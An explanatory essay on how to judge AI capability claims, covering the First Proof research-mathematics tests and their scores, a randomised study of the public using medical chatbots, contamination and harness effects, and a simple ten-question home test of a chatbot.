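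In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI estimates that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. It had initially counted a sixth, but changed its assessment after the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The model was still being trained when it solved two problems on the first weekend and at least three more over the following days, so the score combines results from several versions. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Because of the help and selection, readers cannot infer from five out of ten how often the model would succeed in one unaided attempt.

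### The second batch: one attempt and blind referees

The organisers ran all of the next round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down beforehand what was new about their proof and how hard they thought the problem was.

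Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single fixed prompt. The other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks the results. Each system received the ten problems on a computer that the organisers controlled and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further human input. This was stricter than asking participants to be honest about their help, because they could not give any.

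The organisers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard, and two or three of them judged each solution. They knew that an AI had written it, but not which one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. Scientific American reported that some solutions were borderline, which made the final scores slightly debatable.

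Nature called the test the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. Between them, the four systems got passing grades on seven of the ten problems, but that combined score benefits from four tries. By First Proof's later count, the best harness, ProofCouncil, solved seven for $3,186, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five for $117.

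The seven-out-of-ten figure also depends on how the organisers chose the problems. They had tried candidate problems on several other models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The set is therefore good for finding out what the newest systems can add, but its problems are probably harder than the everyday questions that come up in a mathematician's work.

The third problem shows why the referees mattered. The task was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses holds. The human authors had proved it for probabilities below $10^{-46}$ by connecting it to a famous conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for other probabilities, such as every fraction of the form $1/k$. The referees judged part of this to be new, and all three recommended minor revisions. A grader who only compared answers with the human authors' solution might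 have given this answer a failing grade.

A controlled test can also fail for technical reasons. ProofCouncil returned nothing for the sixth problem, and the team behind the Princeton harness reported that timeouts had apparently corrupted at least four of its calls. These failures reflect how the software ran during the test and are weak evidence about the models' mathematical ability.

### The third batch, and what ten problems can tell us

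The organisers tested five systems on another ten problems between 2 and 5 October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) sets out much the same rules, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. There was one important change. Wrong solutions could now receive negative scores, so a system did better to return nothing than to bluff. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a 2026 paper that reuses the problems, gives the number of correct solutions for every system. The intervals in this table treat the ten problems as a random sample of similar ones, which is generous:

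| System | Correct out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 55% to over 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| MerLean | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| Siege | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Humanize | 0 | 0% to 31% |

Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems and correctly solved three of the other five. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and every solution Humanize returned had major errors.

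First Proof (2026) reports in its results announcement that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in June. It attributes the gain to improvement, which is very likely right given how fast the models are advancing. But the two batches contained different problems, and a gain of two out of ten could easily come from an easier set. The gap between ProofCouncil and Humanize is far too large to be luck. ProofCouncil's lead over a plain query to GPT-6 Astra is less certain, although it also led OpenAI's entry by two in June. In October, ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much as the plain query ($1,888 against $36).

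MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved only four. These scores therefore reflect both the model and the software around it, so a post that names only the model leaves out part of what produced the result.

### Chatbots alone, and people with chatbots

Patients have to talk to a medical chatbot, unlike the systems in First Proof, so a test that leaves patients out can miss the most important source of error. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised study that measured this source of error.

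Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

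The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each chatbot 60 times. They counted an answer as right on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

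People using chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between people and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with more than 90% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Even when the chatbot mentioned the right condition, many people didn't include it in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21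 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were right, which was only slightly better.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two people sent it very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may overstate how well the chatbots did alone, because naming one relevant condition was enough and a longer list is more likely to include one. Scoring the recommended course of action avoids this problem. On that measure the gap was smaller, and Llama 3's lead over the people who used it was not statistically significant. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play patients. Real pain or fear might have made them describe their symptoms more carefully, or less.

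Random assignment makes the comparison between groups strong, but all those responses concern just ten scenarios, so by the variance formula the percentages are much more precise for these ten than for illness in general. Bean and colleagues preregistered the human part of the study and disclose where they departed from the plan. A technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants and change the rule for when to stop collecting data. They added the tests of chatbots alone afterwards to help explain the human results.

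They also found that tests without human participants would not have revealed the same problem. On multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the scenarios, the chatbots sometimes scored above 80% when the people using them scored below 20% on the corresponding scenarios. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on particular scenarios did not predict which ones real people would find hard.

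The woman's caption was about what the chatbot could do, and none of this refutes it. But this shows that the answer would not be enough to decide whether other patients should rely on the chatbot.

### What a controlled test can still miss

Leaked questions are the hardest problem to rule out. Adamczewski and Bloom list five weaknesses in the usual evidence about AI and mathematics, including unreported failures and hidden human help. They argue that controlled testing fixes all of them except contamination, where the solution may have been in the model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example of contamination in their 2023 talk. GPT-4 had perfect results on a set of coding problems published before 5 September 2021 and scored zero on later ones.

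Keeping the answer secret may not be enough if the proof of a similar result is public. First Proof's second batch included a problem about surfaces by Richard Schwartz, who had published a proof of a similar theorem in 2025. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. Schwartz had set the problem partly to test the skill of recognising that an old proof fits a new problem. But without his statement, readers might have thought the systems had made three independent discoveries.

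The task may also be narrower than the claim it is meant to support. First Proof tests whether a system can prove a statement that a mathematician has formulated. The organisers stress that choosing good questions and inventing new concepts are at least as important, and they have no test for those yet. Our clinic test has the same limitation, because it begins after the patient has described her symptoms and ends before anybody acts on the diagnosis.

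Using the same prompt for all 200 patients makes the test fair, but the score applies only to that prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a study finding a liberal bias in ChatGPT had used multiple-choice questions and a further trick that forced the model to give an opinion, so the result might not apply to ordinary conversations. A careful tester can write three or four sensible wordings beforehand and report the score for each.

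The software around the model can matter even more. EconoTimes (2026), a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra officially scored 62.7% on a set of abstract puzzles with the benchmark's standard harness, and 99.9% on the same puzzles with a different connection to the model. OpenAI highlighted the higher score, but both can be honest measurements.

Finally, companies replace models faster than journals publish papers. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the study appeared 16 months later. Current models have far more medical knowledge than GPT-4o did. They may also be better at getting missing details from patients, but only repeating the experiment would show whether they are. First Proof avoids most of the delay by testing, grading and publishing within about two weeks, but each round uses up ten unpublished problems.

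### A test that takes an hour

A casual tester can avoid the worst mistakes with one friend and ten questions. The friend chooses questions of the kind she cares about, with answers that somebody has already checked and that are hard to find online. He sends her the questions and a plausible wrong answer to each, but keeps the correct answers to himself.

She writes down what she is testing and what will count as right. Then she asks each question once in a new temporary chat, with personalisation off and no follow-ups, and saves the first reply whatever it is. She asks all ten again in new chats, this time adding that she thinks the wrong answer he supplied is correct. At two minutes each, the 20 replies take 40 minutes. She copies out the final answers, shuffles them and sends them to her friend, who marks them without knowing which ones followed a hint.

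The post can be as short as "Seven out of ten right on the first try, five out of ten when I suggested a wrong answer." She should add the model's name, the date and the settings, and attach all 20 replies. If she has time for only one question, she should at least report how many times she asked it, what she told the chatbot beforehand and how she checked the answer.

A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the difference between seven and five could easily be luck. Ten questions can usually distinguish an excellent chatbot from a poor one, but not one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time will get at least seven out of ten in 99% of such tests, and one that is right 30% of the time will do so in about 1%.
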